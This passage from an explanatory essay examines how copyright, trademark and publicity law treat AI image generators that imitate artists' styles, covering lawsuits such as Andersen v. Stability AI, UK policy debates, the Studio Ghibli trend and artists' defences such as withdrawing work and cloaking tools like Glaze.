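| Does an output infringe? | A generated picture beside one of hers | Only together with other similarities |
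| Did the training harm her market? | The sales she lost because of the generator | Possibly a great deal |

In the United States, a rule called fair use allows some copying without permission. To decide whether it covers AI training, judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Even if a generated picture infringes no copyright, its effect on that market might therefore count against the developer who copied the originals for training.

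The model that Ogbogu Kalu trained on Hollie Mengert's illustrations raises separate legal questions about training, output and market harm. Kalu copied 32 pictures to train it, which could have been grounds for a claim, but clients such as Disney owned many of them and would have had to bring that claim themselves. A new picture of a princess made with the model would probably not infringe if it resembled none of the 32. To prove market harm, someone would have had to find customers who used the model instead of buying the originals or hiring Mengert.

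### The lawsuits over pictures

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed in January 2023, Sarah Andersen and other artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway for copyright infringement. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the main hearing has been delayed for the second time in 2026 and is now set for 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued. Judge William Orrick will consider whether a few artists can represent everyone in the same position and whether either side should win without a trial. He wrote that he did "not expect to grant any further continuances", but he has not set a trial date.

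The artists also have claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the American trademark statute. They say the company implied their endorsement by promoting its generator with a list of artists' names. They also say the generator copies their trade dress, the look by which buyers recognize who made a product. They describe this as recurring visual elements and techniques that people associate with each artist, which is very close to a definition of signature style. Orrick let these claims go forward in 2024, but that only means they were plausible enough to investigate.

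The defendants in EVOX's lawsuit argue, as part of their defence, that there is no right to a style. EVOX says that about 104,000 of its car photographs were in the data used to train Stable Diffusion. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that Stability AI asked the court to dismiss the case in October 2026. Stability argues that EVOX is trying to own a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. It also argues that training was fair use, that users, not the company, make the pictures, and that EVOX sued too late. A hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

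The argument about the "look" may well succeed against EVOX, because plain backgrounds and even lighting are standard in catalogue photographs. It should be weaker against an illustrator who makes unusual choices, if she can identify a picture from which the generator copied them. The argument about lateness could affect more people. Stability says the three-year limit started by October 2022, when Stable Diffusion and its training data were public. An artist who waited to see how *Andersen* turned out could face the same objection.

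Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal have a simpler complaint against Midjourney because it is about characters. Copyright can protect a distinctive character such as Darth Vader in any style. The studios can therefore win without owning a style, but a victory would do little to help a magazine illustrator who draws different people every week.

Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney wants to narrow the studios' suit by relying on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios reply that a company can still be liable if it intentionally promotes infringement. The outcome matters to artists too, because users nearly always type the artist's name themselves.

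British illustrators have a further problem, because developers did most of their training abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training after failing to show that any took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that Stable Diffusion was not itself an illegal copy, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over generated pictures that carried its watermark, and sought to appeal.

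### Two judges on market dilution

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart on whether developers could train language models on books. Each judge found that the training in his case was fair use, but they disagreed about market dilution, the idea that large numbers of competing works can harm an author even if none of them copies her work.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup gave the idea little weight. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Copyright, in his view, does not protect authors from that kind of competition. (Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, but this was for downloading books from pirate libraries, which Alsup had not excused.)

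In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time. He thought this dilution of the market would often defeat a fair use defence. Meta won because the 13 authors suing it offered hardly any evidence of it.

Chhabria seems right that scale matters, because a model can produce far more novels than even a very good writing teacher. His approach would also suit illustrators, because a judge could consider lost commissions without deciding that anybody owns a style. The US Copyright Office had gone further in a draft report that May, which said that imitating a creator's style might harm her market even if no output resembled a particular work.

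Artists could now offer better evidence of market harm than the plaintiffs did in *Kadrey*. Researchers have found that AI-generated books reduce sales of human-written ones, and that sellers who did not use AI left a stock-image library after it admitted AI images. But an artist would also have to connect her loss to the copying, since she might have lost the same commissions to a generator trained without her pictures. This connection is much easier to show when a model has been fine-tuned on one artist's portfolio.

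Chhabria also expected dilution to hurt established authors less than unknown ones, because readers have no particular reason to look for an unknown author. An illustrator with a famous style might therefore have a weaker claim than someone who draws generic pictures, unless she could show that clients were using imitations of her work.

Neither ruling binds Judge Orrick in *Andersen*. In October 2026, Stability was still asking the judge in the EVOX case to rule that training an image generator was fair use as a matter of law.

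### The Lords and the government

The Lords committee found no clear case for reforming copyright to help Britain's AI industry, but it found a gap in the protection of artists. AI-generated pictures can replace commissioned work by imitating a recognisable style without reproducing a substantial part of any work. In March 2026 the committee recommended new protections against "in the style of" uses and digital replicas, which are realistic imitations of a person's face or voice. It concluded that creators and performers should get "clear, enforceable control over the commercial exploitation of their identity", with safeguards for free expression.

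Most of the evidence behind this recommendation concerned performers. Several witnesses wanted a personality right, which would let people control the use of their likeness or voice. Britain has no such right, so performers rely on several other laws. One is passing off, which stops a trader from misleading customers into thinking that someone else made or endorsed a product. According to Guadamuz, it mostly helps celebrities and others with an established reputation. Guadamuz supported a personality right but opposed copyright in style. The committee did not explain how a court should decide whether a picture was "in the style of" someone.

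The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out twelve days later. It discussed replicas of a person's voice or face, and the government promised to explore whether a new digital replica or personality right would be beneficial. According to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, the government accepts that present law gives people limited control over their image, voice or "style". Ministers had originally preferred to let developers train AI on any work unless its owner opted out. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website said that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected this, and that the government no longer had a preferred option.

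The UK Government replied to the committee on 15 May in its *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026). SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) summarises the committee's concern as imitation of a person's "face, voice or creative style". The government agreed that the law was outdated, but promised a consultation on digital replicas. Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* says this consultation will cover harm from copying someone's likeness without permission. An illustrator's way of drawing elephants is not her likeness in the ordinary sense, so the consultation may not help her.

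The UK government had promised to start its consultation on AI digital replicas in the summer. *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government said again on 1 September that it would hold one, a few days after actors had called for protection against voice cloning. In a letter of 13 October, the committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked the minister when the consultation would begin and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

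Performers are still leading the campaign. In late November, Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett and other actors signed an open letter from their union, Equity, asking for personality rights to stop unauthorised deepfakes, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026).

### The case for a style right

Yi suggests two ways to extend American law to style, one of them by analogy with architecture. Copyright protects the overall form of a building and its arrangement of spaces and elements, but not standard features such as arches. Yi argues that Van Gogh's combination of swirling strokes and vivid colours could similarly be protected, even though nobody could own either one alone.

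The analogy with buildings gives artists less protection than it seems to. Copyright in a building covers that building's design but not the architect's style. Applied to pictures, the same rule would protect the composition of *The Starry Night*, which ordinary copyright would already do if the painting were recent enough. It would not stop someone from making a new picture of an airport in Van Gogh's style.

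Yi's other route is the right of publicity, which in many American states lets people control commercial use of their identity. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court decided in 1988 that this could violate Midler's rights, although the commercial used neither her name nor her picture. The same court later let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue over a robot in a wig and gown that turned letters on a board.

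Midler's case is quite like one in which a company wants a particular illustrator, finds her too expensive and asks a generator for her style. The court's rule covered a widely known singer's distinctive voice, deliberately imitated to sell a product. A style right with the same sensible limits would not affect art students or most private users, but it would protect few illustrators, since most are known mainly to art directors.

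Yi also borrows an argument from the legal scholar Mark Lemley, who expects people to contribute the ideas in generated works while AI supplies the expression. A law that protects only expression would then fail to protect what people contribute. This is a good reason to reconsider what people who use generators should own, but a weaker reason to give earlier artists control over a style, because the law already protects their own pictures.

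The simplest argument for a style right is that it could restore some of the illustrator's income. In the earlier example, the magazine valued an acceptable picture in her style at £1,500 and her own picture at £1,900. An imitation cost £80, so the magazine would pay her at most £400 more than that, or £480, and she needed £700.

Suppose the law forbids imitating the illustrator's style, but the magazine can still generate a generic picture in no particular artist's style for £80. If that picture is worth £1,000 to the magazine, it gains £920 by using it, so it will pay the illustrator up to £980 for her own, and she gets the job back. If the generic picture is worth £1,300, the magazine will pay her at most £680, and she loses the job anyway. A style right therefore helps her only with clients who strongly prefer her style to a generic one.

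Even then, she might do better not to draw the picture. An imitation is worth £500 more to the magazine than the £1,000 generic picture, so she could sell permission to imitate her for up to £500 and spend the two days on other work. Drawing the cover for £980 would leave her only £280 better off than the other work alone. So the right could protect her income without preserving the job of drawing. The right would also have to be cheap to enforce, because hardly anyone hires a lawyer over £500.

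### The case against

A style right would need a way to tell when a picture imitates an artist's style, and people disagree about when that happens. In a pilot study of style transfer, two researchers who rated the same 50 examples agreed only weakly. Artists' styles also change. Abigail Halpin went from bright digital pictures to muted watercolours, and it isn't obvious whether a right should cover both styles or lapse for the one she gave up.

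In music, a jury may have to decide whether a song copies another song or only its style. In 2015 a jury decided that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams had infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up" with their song "Blurred Lines", and the final award was just under $5 million. One appeal judge objected that the ruling let Gaye's family "copyright a musical style". The other judges disagreed, but a songwriter who wants a 1970s party sound may not feel safe relying on that.

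If the law protected styles, other artists would often be the most exposed to lawsuits. In 1992 a judge in New York used trade dress to stop a company from selling Patricia Govezensky's pictures of women in cafés because they looked too much like those of another painter, Itzchak Tarkay. JooHee Yoon could have had similar trouble for borrowing from Roger Duvoisin. He died in 1980, so if a style right lasted as long as copyright now does in many countries, his heirs could object until 2050.

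Parliament could avoid this by applying the right only to generators. That would restore some of the protection that labour costs used to give illustrators, while leaving Yoon free to study Duvoisin's book. This limit would be harder to apply to artists who sketch by hand and colour with AI, as some of the Chinese painters now do.

Ownership is a more serious difficulty, because studios and publishers could demand the right in their contracts, as many already demand copyright. An artist who left might then be unable to work in her own style. Something like this happened to John Fogerty, who wrote "Run Through the Jungle" for his band Creedence Clearwater Revival in 1970. The company that owned the song later sued him, claiming his 1985 single "The Old Man Down the Road" copied it. Fogerty took his guitar into the witness box to explain how he wrote songs, and the jury found in his favour.

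The British Equity Collecting Society, a performers' organisation, told the Lords committee that people should be able to license rights in their digital replicas but not sign those rights away completely. The same rule would help illustrators, although a studio could still ask for a decades-long exclusive licence. In 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against including artistic style in a federal law on digital replicas.

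### The Studio Ghibli test

The craze for Ghibli-style pictures in March 2025 is a good test of these arguments, because the imitation was obvious and the studio had not agreed to it. Most users turned family photographs or jokes into pictures with soft backgrounds and round, simple faces. The White House posted one of a weeping woman being arrested by an immigration officer. People also shared a clip of Hayao Miyazaki calling an AI animation "an insult to life itself", although he said this years before ChatGPT, about a computer-generated creature that dragged itself along by its head.

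Under existing law, Ghibli might have a claim if OpenAI copied its films for training. This could depend on the country, since Japan allows copying for machine learning unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner. A claim about the outputs might be possible for a picture with Totoro in it, but would be weak for most of the pictures, such as one of a family on a beach, because they do not copy any scene or character from the films.

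Market harm is also hard to find, because hardly anyone would have hired the studio to redraw a holiday photograph. Some freelancers sold portraits in the Ghibli style before 2025, and they could easily have lost customers. But a style right would not have helped them, because they were imitating Ghibli themselves and the studio could have used the right to stop their sales.

It is also unclear who would own the style. Miyazaki and Isao Takahata worked on the television series *Heidi, Girl of the Alps* in 1974, eleven years before they and others founded Ghibli, and another company produced *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind* in 1984. Both look much like the later Ghibli films. The broadcaster Nippon TV took control of Ghibli in 2023, and might now decide who could draw this way. In 2015 a former Ghibli producer started Studio Ponoc, whose first feature, *Mary and the Witch's Flower*, was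 made by a former Ghibli director and many former Ghibli staff. It looks so much like a Ghibli film that a broad style right could have stopped it.

So a right for studios looks like a bad idea. Ghibli already has copyright in its films and characters and trademarks in its name, and its animators would probably receive no licence fees. A right limited to individual artists is easier to defend. It would resemble OpenAI's rule at the time, which barred the styles of living artists but allowed those of studios. It would still leave a gap for someone like Miyazaki, whose personal style is almost the same as his studio's.

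Misuse such as the White House picture may need a different remedy. A studio might reasonably object if people believed it had approved a political message, and laws against false endorsement can deal with that without giving the studio control over its style. But few people would have thought that Ghibli had drawn the White House picture.

### Taking work offline

Artists can also try to protect themselves without going to court. Lin's study of DeviantArt also covered 1,467 artists who posted on Instagram. Compared with craft makers, the digital artists in this group posted less on DeviantArt after it added its generator, but not less on Instagram. This suggests that they were still making pictures but were withdrawing from a site that had angered them. DeviantArt stopped including artists' work in the training data by default after two days, but artists remained worried.

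The reaction was stronger on LOFTER, a Chinese site where people share art and fan fiction. Huang, Fu and Ghose (2023), whose study Lin summarises, found that artists published 40% to 50% fewer works after LOFTER introduced an image generator in March 2023. They still posted less than before after LOFTER removed the generator. Artists who had posted the most, and so had the most work to protect, cut back more than the rest, as did those who also used other sites and could show their work there.

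Another study in Lin's review followed photographers on a stock image site that had released 25,000 pictures for AI research. Those whose pictures were in the set cut their uploads by 40% and were more likely to leave. Professional and popular photographers reacted more strongly. A website loses good contributors this way, which gives it a reason to ask permission next time.

Switching platforms and taking down pictures are less effective at protecting a style. Instagram's owner, Meta, trains its own models on public posts, so an artist who moves there from DeviantArt and posts publicly is still supplying pictures to an AI developer. Fine-tuning also needs very few pictures. If an illustrator with 400 pictures online takes down 350, the remaining 50 are still more than Kalu needed to imitate Mengert. She would have to remove nearly everything, including copies on her clients' websites, but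 then art directors couldn't find her.

An artist's refusal to license her work for training affects only the developers who ask. The UK government says developers must get licences for copyright works "unless they can show an existing copyright exception applies", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. But that doesn't help her much if the training happens abroad. In the United States, neither Judge Alsup nor Judge Chhabria counted lost fees for training licences as harm to the authors' market. Refusal still keeps a picture library from selling her work for training, and it may satisfy her conscience, but it can't remove what a model has already learned.

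### Cloaking

Some artists alter their pictures before posting them so that a generator trained on them will learn the wrong style. The best-known tool for this is Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023. It makes small changes that are hard for people to see but alter how a model represents the style, so that a charcoal portrait might be represented more like an abstract painting. Someone who fine-tunes a generator on the altered pictures should get a poor imitation of the artist's style.

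In tests by its developers, which included ratings by artists, Glaze disrupted more than 90% of imitation attempts. But Robert Hönig and colleagues (2024) later tested Glaze and two similar tools, and found that an imitator could get around all three with modest effort and no great expertise. They concluded that the changes such tools make to images "cannot reliably protect artists". Glaze's developers updated the tool and have never claimed that it would work forever, but other researchers reported in 2025 that they could detect and remove several kinds of protection.

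An artist has to choose how to protect a picture when she posts it, but an imitator can save the file and wait for a better way to get around the protection. An update to Glaze in 2026 doesn't protect a copy that somebody downloaded in 2023. Cloaking also can't protect pictures the artist posted before she heard of it. Some artists dislike the visible texture that stronger settings leave on areas of flat colour.

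It can still be worth a few minutes if the likely imitator is a hobbyist and not a company. Kalu put little time or money into his model of Mengert's work and had no particular attachment to her style. If her pictures had given poor results, he might have trained the model on another illustrator's instead.
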